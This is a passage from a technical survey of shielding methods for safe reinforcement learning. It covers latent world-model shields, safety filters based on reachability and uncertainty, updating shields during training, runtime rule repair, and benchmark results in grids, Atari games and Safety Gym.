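Runtime tests are also poorly suited to accidents that happen by chance and without warning. If crossing the ledge can end in a fall in one candidate model but not in another, the algorithm blocks crossing, and no number of safe crossings would contradict the model that includes the fall. If the only candidate is the model without falls, only a fall can contradict it. The method is more useful when a danger has harmless early signs. For example, a robot whose wheels slip a few centimetres at Start can reject a model that assumes a dry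 floor before it reaches the Ledge.

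## Checking actions with imagined rollouts in a latent world model

The shields described so far need a state with only a few variables, but many robots rely almost entirely on a camera. An image of 64 by 64 colour pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and dividing the range of each into two intervals would give 2¹²²⁸⁸ cells. Builders who work with images therefore train a neural network to compress them, and they check actions by predicting how the compressed state will change.

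### How a latent world model predicts the future

Many of these shields use a world model from Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning agents that learn their policies from imagined rollouts. The model's internal state, called the latent state, has two parts, h and z. h is a running memory that the model updates from its previous state and the last action. z holds information that h alone does not determine, such as how far a vehicle's wheels just slipped. In one image-based task from He and colleagues, h consists of 200 numbers and z of 30.

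At each step in training, the model makes two estimates of z, one from h and the current image, the other from h alone. Training makes the two estimates more similar, so the model learns to predict z without an image. It can then run on its own by repeatedly picking an action, updating h and sampling z. Other networks turn latent states back into images and predict rewards.

Because the model samples z at random, two rollouts from the same state can end differently. In an accurate model of the Ledge, about 2% of crossings would end in a fall.

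### Latent shielding

He and colleagues turned such a model into a shield by adding a network that classifies latent states as safe or unsafe. The environment supplies the correct labels during training, and errors on unsafe states count three times as much as errors on safe ones. This weighting reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms.

When the agent proposes an action, the shield does the following:

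1. Create a list of N zeros, one for each future to be sampled.
2. Start from the current latent state, apply the proposed action and let the agent's policy choose the remaining actions until the rollout has H steps. A little random noise in these actions can widen the range of futures.
3. If the label network classifies any of the H predicted states as unsafe, change this rollout's zero to a one.
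4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N rollouts, then divide the number of ones by N.
5. If this share is at most the threshold ε, execute the proposed action.
6. Otherwise, test the other actions until one has a safe future. If none does, execute a random action.

In a grid world, the shield used 20 rollouts of two steps each and a final threshold of about 0.15. At a threshold of exactly 0.15, it blocks an action if at least 4 of the 20 rollouts are unsafe. After the shield blocks an action, an engineer can decode the unsafe rollouts into images to see what the model predicted.

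He et al. trained five agents with each method. In a fixed grid world, the shielded agents entered 0.30 unsafe squares per test episode, compared with 2.25 for unshielded ones. On randomly generated grids, the figures were 4.5 and 33.7. Bounded prescience shielding, an earlier method that looks ahead in the environment's own simulator, had no violations in either setting. The latent shield helped much less during training on the random grids, where violations fell only from about 15,300 to 14,000. The shield has to learn what is unsafe from violations, so some are unavoidable.

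In a second task, a car had to drive up to a cliff edge without going over. When the controls had a 50% chance of sticking at each step, the shielded agents went over the edge 0.18 times per episode and the unshielded ones 0.54 times. When the chance was 10%, neither went over in testing, and the shielded agents earned less reward (8.57 compared with 10.76). Over-blocking could explain the lower reward, but the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. He and colleagues also penalized their agents for violations and blocked actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shield.

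### How it differs from a synthesised shield

Synthesising a shield requires solving a finite model. Latent shielding samples imagined futures instead, so it works with images but cannot rule out harm in futures it did not sample. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that shields based on sampled rollouts or learned latent states generally lack guarantees when the amount of data is finite.

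Sampling can miss a danger even if the model is perfect. If crossing carries a 2% risk of a fall, 20 rollouts will contain no fall about two times in three, the same as for 20 real crossings. A shield that blocks crossing only if a rollout contains a fall would permit it just as often. If the shield sends the robot back to Start, it draws new samples each time the robot returns to the Ledge to try again, and the probability that it permits at least one of three attempts is 96%.

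With a threshold above zero, sampling error can make the shield allow actions that are too risky or block acceptable ones. At ε = 0.15 and 20 rollouts, it allows an action with a true risk of 30% about 11% of the time and blocks an action with a true risk of 10% about 13% of the time. More rollouts reduce both error rates but take more computing time at every step.

The rollouts also follow the agent's own policy, whereas a synthesised shield assumes the safest continuation. He and colleagues chose this to avoid spending computing time on futures the agent is unlikely to cause, but it can lead to over-blocking. Suppose the ledge is so worn that 40% of crossings end in a fall, and the agent always crosses. About 8 of the 20 rollouts that begin with the walk to the Ledge then end in Fallen, so the shield blocks the walk. A synthesised shield would allow the walk and block only the crossing,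 because the robot can still turn back at the Ledge. The rollouts don't include this option or the shield's own intervention at the Ledge.

Using the agent's own policy in the rollouts can be an advantage when the agent is reckless. Rollouts long enough to include many crossings would show the accumulated risk. A shield that checks each decision separately misses this risk if its estimates are based on careful behaviour afterwards.

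Like other shields, this one can permit unsafe actions because its horizon is short. Its random backup action may also be as dangerous as the action it replaces.

### A critic for later dangers and a policy for backup

Longer rollouts reveal later dangers but accumulate more prediction error, as in the nα bound. Approximate model-based shielding (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) therefore keeps rollouts at 15 steps and adds a safety critic, a network that estimates the cost of what happens afterwards.

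They also replace the safe-or-unsafe label with a predicted cost. A safe state costs 0 and an unsafe one costs C, and later costs count for less by a factor γ per step. For each rollout, the shield adds up the discounted costs and the critic's estimate for the last state. The rollout counts as unsafe if the total reaches

γ^(T−1) · C,

which is the cost of one violation at step T. With T = 30, the shield looks twice as far ahead as the rollouts themselves. In the conveyor-belt example, the critic can learn that standing on the belt is costly even if the vat of acid lies beyond the last predicted state.

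The critic works less well when harm is possible but not certain, because it estimates an average over futures. With γ = 0.99, a rollout counts as unsafe if its cost reaches about 0.75 · C. Suppose every rollout of a proposed action ends in a state with a 50% chance of later harm. An accurate critic adds at most 0.5 · C, so every rollout counts as safe and the shield permits the action. Goodall and Belardinelli also train two critics and use the lower estimate, because overestimated costs make the shield block too many actions. If both estimates are too low, using the lower one makes the shield more likely to permit an unsafe action.

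The method also adds a separate backup policy, trained in the world model to minimise costs and ignore rewards. This policy replaces the random action in latent shielding. An engineer who already has a reliable backup, such as braking a car, can use that instead. Early in training, the learned backup policy offers little protection, because the world model, the critic and the policy all start from scratch.

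In the experiments, the accepted risk was 10%. The shield subtracted 9 percentage points as a margin for estimation errors, so it allowed an action only if at most 5 of 512 rollouts were unsafe. Crossing with a 2% risk would produce about 10 unsafe rollouts on average, and the shield would block it about 94% of the time. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, discusses adding the margin to the accepted risk instead. That would avoid most needless blocks but let through some actions above the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli chose to subtract the margin, and their 2023 method had fewer violations than the same agent without a shield in all five Atari games tested.

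### Agents that fight the shield

In Atari games, avoiding harm often helps the agent score. This is less true in Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks where the shortest route to a goal can lead through a hazard. In their 2024 extension to continuous control, Goodall and Belardinelli found that the original method's returns varied widely in Safety Gym. They suspect a cycle in which the agent steers towards a hazard, the shield's backup policy brakes, and the agent steers towards the hazard again.

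Their remedy is to give the agent information about safety during training, which they do in three alternative ways:

- A penalty critic subtracts a multiple of the expected cost from the reward.
- A second version also scales the reward for each action by how likely the backup policy is to stay safe after it, compared with the average for that state.
- A third version subtracts the cost as well, and it gives little weight to the rewards in imagined rollouts that contain a violation.

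All three versions had fewer violations than a Dreamer agent trained with an adjustable safety penalty, but they learned more slowly. In a run ten times as long, the simplest version appeared to become unstable, while the other two did not. The shield's rollouts follow the agent's policy, so a more careful agent should also trigger fewer unnecessary blocks.

### Filters that assume the safest continuation

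More recent work returns to checking, as a synthesised shield does, whether the agent can still avoid harm if it acts as safely as possible from now on. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) do this with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which failure is inevitable. They call their shield a latent safety filter.

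A classifier first gives each latent state z a safety score ℓ(z), which is negative if harm is visible in that state. The filter then needs the value V(z), which satisfies

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] },

where z′ is the next latent state and E is the average over the model's predictions. The minimum records the worst score along the way, and the maximum represents the agent's safest action. A negative value means that the agent can no longer avoid harm. States with values of zero or more play the role of the winning region.

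A latent state has too many dimensions for an exact solution, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which also trains a backup policy. At runtime, the filter predicts the next state and switches to the backup policy if that state's value is at or below a small threshold.

This removes the over-blocking caused by an agent's own reckless policy, but the average in the formula can hide rare accidents. Suppose ℓ is 1 for Start, Ledge and Goal and −1 for Fallen. Crossing with a 2% risk then has an average value of

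0.98 · 1 + 0.02 · (−1) = 0.96.

A filter with a threshold of 0.4 on this average would block crossing only when the risk is at least 30%, while the winning-region algorithm blocks it at any risk above zero. Nakamura and colleagues note that using the worst of several samples instead of the average could make the filter more cautious.

### Tests with a car, blocks and a bag of sweets

The first test checked the filter against an exact solution. A simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the world model learned from 2,000 random drives recorded as images and headings. The filter wrongly classified about 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of the safe states as unsafe. The car started from 250 states where it could still avoid the obstacle, and the backup policy kept it safe in 240 of those cases.

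Nakamura and colleagues then removed all right turns from the training data. The new filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. Here, the missing data made the filter block safe actions rather than allow unsafe ones, because the model had no examples of the turn that would avoid the collision.

In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In 50 trials, the robot knocked over a red block 36% of the time without the filter and 20% of the time with it. The filtered robot lifted the green block safely in the other 80%. The results of an alternative filter, which estimated the probability of a violation, depended heavily on its threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, violations occurred in 28% of trials. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced violations to 22% but prevented the robot from finishing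 in 70% of trials.

The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles, small round sweets that are hard to simulate. The filter had to keep the arm from spilling any. Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter's world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe grasps and 150 of spills. To get an unsafe policy, they trained the arm on demonstrations with the bag sealed on the inside, so it learned to lift the bag from the wrong end.

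This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, it spilled only one Skittle. The improvement is large, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the filtered policy's spill rate is 8% to 55% (Clopper–Pearson). A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so there was no sign of over-blocking.

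The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a different background. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the dynamics model had no data on how stiffer bags move.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model can produce a plausible future even for a situation it has no data on. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car and a model whose training data never included driving into a certain forbidden area. When the model predicted such a drive, the car in the prediction suddenly appeared in a safe place outside the area. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive into the area.

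Seo and colleagues count unreliable predictions as failures. They train an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random values and all predict the next latent state. They measure uncertainty as the spread of the combined prediction minus the average spread of the individual predictions. If all the networks predict the same 50–50 outcome, the result is zero, because their probabilities agree even though the outcome is random. The result is large if each network confidently predicts something different.

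Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction, which sets limits from held-out data, to determine how much disagreement is acceptable. They record the uncertainty along trajectories kept out of training and reduce each trajectory to one high but not extreme value. With 99 trajectories and an accepted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th smallest of these values. For a new trajectory from the same source, there is then at least a 95% chance that its value falls within the threshold.

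The guarantee limits one cause of over-blocking, false alarms in familiar situations, but does not cover how many unfamiliar situations the filter detects. In a test where the training data never included the danger, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states it recognised to 85%.

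The filter computes V as before, but the safety score is now also negative when the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The backup policy therefore learns to turn away before the agent reaches a situation that the model cannot predict.

Seo and colleagues compared filters in a simulated task where a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. They tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

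| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement between networks | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With variance between predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding the disagreement measure reduced failures by a third, but the filter intervened about five times as often, and the robot ran out of time more often. The simpler measure in the last row, which does not separate ignorance from randomness, had about the same failure rate but left far more attempts unfinished.

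Seo and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where the player pulls a block from a tower and places it on top. The training data contained 480 successful attempts, 90 collapses and 150 random movements without contact. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it collapsed less often with the new filter than with the one that ignored uncertainty.

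Agreement between the networks does not prove that an action is safe, just as it does not for several models built from one log. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations and that their guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole system.

### Adapting the filter and choosing what to encode

The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares predicted latent states with the ones that follow during operation, and uses the errors to build a set of plausible states around each new prediction. It scores an action by the lowest value in this set, so larger errors make it more cautious. An earlier method adjusted its threshold according to how well V matched its own training target. That can fail because a value function trained in a wrong model may fit that model perfectly. Measuring real prediction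 errors avoids this problem, but the filter can react to an error only after it occurs.

Two other papers make latent filters more flexible. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one filter for many rules, and the user sets the rule at runtime with an image of the situation to avoid. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces the sudden switch to a backup policy with smaller corrections. Its filter limits how quickly the safety value may fall and can compare thousands of candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds. The test task was again lifting a bag of Skittles.

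All these filters depend on what information the encoder keeps. If it maps a sound ledge and a crumbling one to the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines the resulting over-blocking and compares three ways to use safety labels. Builders can train a classifier on a finished world model, as Nakamura and colleagues did for the bag. They can include the labels in the world model's own training, as He and colleagues did, which makes the encoder more likely to keep details that matter for safety. Or they can train a separate encoder on the labels alone and leave the world model unchanged.

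## Running and updating a shield while the agent learns

A learned model, whether a neural network or a table of counts, is least accurate at the start of training, when the agent also makes the most mistakes. The operator has to decide when to switch the shield on, how often to recompute it, what to allow when no action meets the safety limit, and whether the agent may sometimes bypass the shield to collect data.

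### When to switch the shield on

The operator can finish the model before training begins, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. But no shield protects the system while someone collects the samples needed to build the model, so Brorholt and colleagues consider this approach hardly applicable in the real world.

He et al. start training with their latent shield off, because a shield that relies on an untrained label network could block the exploration that would correct the labels. This leaves the agent unprotected early in training, when it most needs protection.

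Brorholt and colleagues switch the shield on before the first episode. Because they assume a known transition graph, their first model already contains every possible accident, though not its probability. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each state. Training runs as a loop:

1. Before the first episode, and again after every 1,000 episodes, a program estimates the probabilities from all transitions so far and computes a new shield.
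2. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it falls back on the actions within one percentage point of the safest.
3. At 5% of steps, the agent takes a random action, whether or not the shield allows it. Otherwise it takes the allowed action with the highest expected reward.
4. The program records the transition and updates the reward table.

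### Three estimators and two attitudes

The experiments compared three ways to estimate the probabilities. Suppose the builder of the delivery robot knows that crossing the ledge leads to either Goal or Fallen.

- The point estimate adds nine imaginary observations of each possible outcome to the real ones. It puts the risk of a fall at 50% before the first crossing and at 9/118, or 7.6%, after 100 crossings without a fall.
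- The PAC intervals use Hoeffding's inequality with an overall confidence of 90%.
- Linearly updating intervals (LUI) start wide, and the starting interval counts as much as 10 real observations. If the data contradict it, it counts as only 5 and gives way sooner. An upper bound that starts at 100% drops to 10/110, or 9.1%, after 100 crossings without a fall.

To meet a 5% limit, the robot would need 162 crossings without a fall using the point estimate, 190 using LUI and 738 using Hoeffding's inequality. Only the Hoeffding intervals come with a guarantee for a finite amount of data.

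Brorholt and colleagues also tried both a cautious shield, which judges an action by the worst probabilities in the intervals, and an optimistic shield, which uses the best. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the cautious shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

A cautious shield relies mostly on the fallback until the first update. This may not restrict the agent much, because the fallback allows any action whose worst-case risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. If four untried actions all have a worst-case risk close to 100%, the fallback allows all four.

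### Results in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues trained 100 agents for each setting. The table gives the average results of the final policies with the default shield, which was cautious, used LUI and changed every 1,000 episodes.

| Environment | States | Danger | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Another aircraft that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
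| Antlion | 400 | A predator towards which the agent can slip | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Holes scattered among several goals | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | Slipping on the more rewarding of two roads | 5.12 | 0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | A gravity well close to the rewards | 8.27 | 3.9% |

In the gravity environment, 99.2% of episodes were unsafe without a shield, and 4.5% were unsafe with a shield that used the true probabilities. The learned shield was about as safe as the one that used the true probabilities, but the agent earned less than half as much reward with it.

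During training, agents with the learned shield had about as many accidents as agents with the true model in most environments. Unshielded agents generally had more, especially in crossroads and gravity. Every agent received a penalty for accidents, but in those two environments the unshielded agents gained enough reward from risky behaviour to outweigh the penalty.

The 8.3% in aircraft is above the shield's 5% limit but consistent with the method, because the limit applies to each decision and does not hold when the shield uses the fallback. In aircraft, the shield used the fallback most of the time.

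### Why caution made some policies less safe

In aircraft, the cautious shields did not always produce the safer policies. Brorholt and colleagues trace this to the route the agent happens to find first. The agent visits the states on this route often, so their intervals become narrow, while those elsewhere stay wide. The familiar route then looks safer than an unexplored one even if it is not, and the shield keeps the agent on it.

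The same thing can happen to the delivery robot. Suppose the detour is closed and the robot has to cross one of two ledges.

| | First ledge | Second ledge |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of a fall | 8% | 2% |
| Crossings so far | 400 | 20 |
| Falls so far | 32 | 0 |
| LUI lower bound | 7.8% | 0% |
| LUI upper bound | 10.2% | 33.3% |

Neither upper bound meets the 5% limit, so a cautious shield uses the fallback and allows only the first ledge, which is four times as dangerous as the second. New data then come almost entirely from the first ledge, so the upper bound for the second hardly changes. An optimistic shield compares the lower bounds and allows only the second ledge. It would do the same if the second ledge were more dangerous and the robot had been lucky, but further crossings would soon reveal the error.

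The fallback may also explain an odd result in antlion. In one run of 10,000 episodes, an agent whose shield used point estimates almost never left the area around the start, while agents with cautious interval shields found narrow paths to the goal. Point estimates for untried actions are moderate, so actions that lead away from the predator can look several percentage points safer than the rest. The fallback then allows only those actions. With wide intervals, all untried actions look equally bad and remain available. This explanation is a guess, and measuring the fallback rate near the start could help check it.

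### Exploring outside the shield

An agent that always obeys a cautious shield may never learn which untried actions are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it acts at random. When they restricted these steps to actions the shield allowed, the agent generally stopped trying new actions once the shield had found an acceptable route. This kept the agent from finding better routes in the antlion and gravity environments, but did no harm in some others, where the first route was good enough.

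When the delivery robot explores this way, half of its random actions at the Ledge are crossings, so it crosses on 2.5% of its visits and falls once in 2,000 visits on average. If its observed fall rate matches the true rate of 2% per crossing, the point estimate reaches the 5% limit after about 270 crossings. These take about 10,800 visits, and the robot falls about five times. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much damage a fall does, and for many physical machines it would not be.

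Brorholt and colleagues suggest two refinements that they have not tested. The random steps could favour states and actions with little data, so that each risk yields more information. The operator could also start with an optimistic shield and gradually demand more safety. The relative shield of Jansen and colleagues would suit this schedule because its threshold can change during a run. The threshold can also vary between states according to the lowest risk achievable in each.

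### How often to recompute

Estimating the model and computing the shield take the most time in the loop, so updating less often saves time. The update interval's effect on the final policy varied widely. Each cell in the table gives the reward and the share of unsafe episodes.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94; 12.9% | −10.74; 9.7% | 78.71; 5.4% | −2.32; 0% |
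| 500 | 14.99; 10.5% | −10.46; 11.0% | 84.78; 4.1% | 2.95; 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 14.89; 8.3% | 5.27; 4.5% | 57.05; 3.6% | 8.27; 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 14.81; 7.8% | 6.17; 3.7% | 54.40; 3.6% | 11.02; 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 14.72; 7.0% | 6.06; 4.0% | 57.93; 3.6% | 12.92; 8.2% |

Frequent updates made the policy less safe and lowered its reward in antlion, but raised the reward by up to half in sinkholes. Crossroads is not in the table because the update interval made no difference there.

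Updating the shield can lower the reward at first because the agent has adapted to the old shield. In antlion, sinkholes and gravity, the reward dropped after the first update and recovered as the agent learned what the new shield allowed. Early updates may also do lasting damage. After 250 episodes the model has about a quarter of the data it would have after 1,000, so the agent is more likely to get stuck on whatever route it knows by then. This explanation would fit the results in antlion and gravity but not those in sinkholes. An operator probably has to find a good update schedule by experiment.

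Repeated updates also weaken the confidence level, for the same reason as the repeated checks that Kueffner and colleagues criticise. The operator can use confidence sequences or divide the permitted error among the planned updates. For ten updates at 90% overall confidence, each update is allowed a 1% error.

### Changing the shield during an episode

Brorholt and colleagues change the shield only between episodes. This is essential for shields that limit total risk. Heck and colleagues prove that updating such a shield at every step can allow unsafe policies, even if every version of the shield is safe.

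Suppose that in the example with the lift, where the limit on total risk is 50%, the robot always proposes to jump and the shield updates immediately:

- If the lift goes left, the shield checks whether it can add the left jump to the permitted actions. The total risk would be 50%, so it allows the jump.
- If the lift goes right, the left jump is not on the list, because that update never took place. The shield checks the right jump, again arrives at 50% and allows it.

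Each of the two updated shields is safe on its own. But the lift determines which one applies, and it is always the one that permits the next jump, so the robot falls every time. The total risk calculation is valid only if the same shield applies on both sides.

If the shield is updated only between episodes and the robot first proposes a jump on the left, the shield blocks that jump. From the next episode on, it permits left jumps and continues to block right ones, so the robot falls in at most half of the episodes. The operator can still intervene during an episode by restricting the agent to the safest actions, because this cannot raise the risk on any branch.

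A delivery robot that runs continuously has no natural episodes. Its operator could treat each day as an episode, but the risk limit would then apply to each day separately. A limit of 5% a day permits a risk of about 40% over ten days.

### Combining and repairing rules at runtime

Sometimes the rule changes while the model stays the same, for example when a robot discovers an obstacle. Computing a new shield from scratch may take too long, and preparing one for every combination of 20 possible obstacles would require more than a million shields. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prepare one shield per obstacle and combine them when needed. In each state, they keep only the actions that all the relevant shields allow. They then repeatedly delete states where no action is left, as in the algorithm for the winning region.

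The deletions are necessary because two rules can conflict. If avoiding one obstacle requires a left turn and avoiding another requires a right turn, the position is safe under each shield alone, but no action satisfies both. The result is as permissive as a shield computed from scratch, because any action that is safe under the combined rule is also safe under each separate rule. The search is faster because the separate shields have already removed many actions.

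A new rule can also come too late for the robot to obey it. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything beyond the robot's sensor range as an obstacle, so the robot never makes a move that is safe only if the unseen area is free. They argue that this restricts the robot little because distant obstacles rarely affect the next action. The argument relies on the obstacles being stationary, since a moving one could enter an area the robot had already found free.

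In navigation tests, the robot stayed safe in every run. Preparing the shields took minutes, and combining them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than recomputing from scratch. A few seconds is still too long for a fast vehicle. The tests used a given model of the robot's motion; a learned model would add its own errors.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes how a shield can use new knowledge about the environment without being recomputed. An expert writes a shield whose limits depend on what the agent currently knows, and proves it safe in this general form. As measurements come in, statistically sound inference narrows the possible values of the unknown quantities, and the shield allows more actions. This reduces computation at runtime but requires more work from the expert, who has to identify the unknown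 quantities in advance.

If the environment breaks an assumption behind the shield, the rules may need repair. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The design assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

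Their system checks this assumption at every step. When the environment violates it, a program that learns logical rules from examples rewrites the assumptions and, if necessary, weakens the goals, and the system then computes a new shield. The rules belong to a restricted class called GR(1), for which this computation takes polynomial time, so the system can do it during operation. In tests with the mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest, agents with the repaired shields followed all the logical rules and earned close to the best possible reward.

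Complying with a repaired rule may guarantee less than complying with the original. When water and methane rise together, either the flood rule or the explosion rule has to be relaxed, and an engineer should decide in advance which one. The repaired rules are readable, so an engineer can check what the program changed. Repair also begins only after the violation, when the original guarantee may no longer hold. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues) addresses a similar gap in shields that use a dynamics model. After a major change in the environment, these shields cannot guarantee safety until the model has adjusted, so the method adapts the safety constraints in the meantime.

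### What to log

For every step, an operator should record the version of the shield, the action the agent preferred, the action it took and whether it was exploring outside the shield. The operator can then separate falls during exploration, which are a risk of collecting data, from falls after an action the shield approved, which are evidence about the model's accuracy.

The **rate of blocking** is the share of steps at which the shield rejects the agent's preferred action. It should fall as the agent learns what the shield allows. A jump after an update means that the new shield differs sharply from the old one. A rate near zero may mean that the agent is careful or that the shield permits everything. Testing the shield in a simulator with a few actions known to be dangerous shows which is the case.

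**Rate of fallback.** The agreed limit does not apply at fallback steps, so the operator should count them separately. Recording both ends of the risk interval for the safest action helps explain each fallback. If even the lower end exceeds the limit, the place is probably too dangerous and the agent should avoid it. If only the upper end exceeds the limit, the model needs more data.

**Excluded transitions.** A single transition that the model rules out proves the model wrong, provided the sensors identified the states correctly, whereas an unusual number of falls can be bad luck. After such a transition, the operator should stop the agent or switch to a backup, add the transition to the model and recompute the shield. If the transition graph is fixed, detecting these transitions needs a separate check, because the estimators of Brorholt and colleagues assign probabilities only to outcomes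 already in the graph.

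## What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks show

Researchers compare shielding methods by running them on simulated tasks and counting how often each agent breaks the safety rule, because an operator's log covers only one robot in one building.

### Test suites and measures

Gridworlds are the simplest tests. They have few states and known transition probabilities, so researchers can compute the correct shield and compare a learned one with it. Training is also fast enough to repeat many times. But success in a gridworld is weak evidence that a shield will work with camera images or continuous motion.

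Atari games test agents that see only the screen. A program labels events such as "hit" or "out of oxygen", and researchers combine these labels into a safety rule. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine must avoid being hit or running out of oxygen, and must never surface without a rescued diver.

Safety Gym adds driving tasks with continuous motion. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, also has walking robots. The most complex robot, a humanoid, has 348 numbers in its state and 17 in each action.

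Papers usually report some of four measures: violations during training, violations after training, reward and computing time. A shield can affect the first two differently. In the cliff-driving task of He and colleagues, when the controls seldom stuck, neither shielded nor unshielded agents had any violations after training, but the shielded agents had gone over the cliff 58 times while learning and the unshielded agents 90 times. On randomly generated grids, the shield mainly reduced violations after training. Those later violations do damage wherever the agent trained, while violations during training do damage only if it trained on a physical machine rather than in a simulator.

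Reward partly reflects safety when it includes penalties for violations. On the random grids, shielded agents scored about 1,260 points more per episode than unshielded ones. Each violation carried a 40-point penalty, so avoiding 29 violations per episode accounts for about 1,170 of those points. On the fixed grid, avoided penalties account for only about 80 of the 1,900 points gained. A better world model may explain some of the rest, because in a visual check the shielded agent's model made the best predictions over ten frames.

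Raw violation counts from different papers are not comparable because in some, an episode ends at the first violation and adds only one to the total, while in others the agent keeps playing and can add hundreds of thousands.

### Latent shielding in grids, Atari games and Safety Gym

He et al. compared their latent shield with the same Dreamer agent without a shield, Dreamer with the simulator-based bounded prescience shield, and CPO, which has no world model.

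On the fixed grid, the latent shield reduced training violations from 2,306 to 1,262, a clear difference given the variation between runs. On the random grids, the reduction of about 1,300 is only about half its standard error, so it could easily be chance. CPO had 16,455 and 18,705 violations, but it trained for twice as many steps, so its totals overstate its relative violation rate. In the cliff task, it trained five times as long.

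The simulator-based shield had no violations on the grids. In the cliff task, when the controls often stuck, it had 80 violations during training, compared with 92 for the latent shield and 158 without a shield. The latent shield was off for the first 60 episodes of the cliff task, so some of its 92 violations don't reflect how well it works. The simulator-based shield was also at a disadvantage because He and colleagues had to round its continuous actions to four values.

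In the 2023 Atari tests, Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent for 10 million steps. They compared their shield with an unshielded DreamerV3 agent, DreamerV3 with an adjustable safety penalty, and IQN and Rainbow, two standard Atari algorithms that receive no information about safety.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Fewest among the other three | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
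|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 188,363 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 108,000 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 284,909 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 53,516 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations by 21% to 97%. In Enduro, a driving game, both IQN and Rainbow still crashed less often than the shielded agent, so changing the learning algorithm can improve safety more than adding a shield. Goodall and Belardinelli have no firm explanation but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to this game.

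The penalty baseline looks poorly tuned. In Enduro and Kung-Fu Master, it had more violations than the same agent without a penalty. Goodall and Belardinelli kept all settings fixed across games and acknowledge that the penalty method may be more sensitive to tuning.

Each number in the table comes from a single training run, and the scores are from the best episode of that run. Goodall and Belardinelli had tested an earlier version of the shield on two of the same games, again with one run each. In Seaquest, the shield lowered the best score from 11,400 to 7,040 in that test but raised it thirtyfold in the later one. The two tests used different versions of Dreamer and slightly different rules, which may explain the reversal, but single runs are not enough to rule out chance. Violations in Seaquest fell in both tests, by 69% and 45%, so the reduction in violations is more credible than the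 gain in score.

In their 2024 Safety Gym tests, Goodall and Belardinelli ran each method five times and reported confidence intervals. They combined the shield with each of three penalties and compared these versions with a baseline, DreamerV3 with an adjustable penalty and no shield. The ranges below cover the three shielded versions.

| Task | Violations, baseline | Violations, shielded | Return, baseline | Return, shielded |
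|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, easier course | 24,996 | 9,354 to 13,937 | 19.15 | 17.32 to 18.19 |
| Simple robot, harder course | 52,157 | 29,720 to 30,839 | 15.78 | 9.16 to 10.64 |
| Car, easier course | 28,639 | 11,423 to 14,500 | 11.23 | 5.86 to 8.87 |

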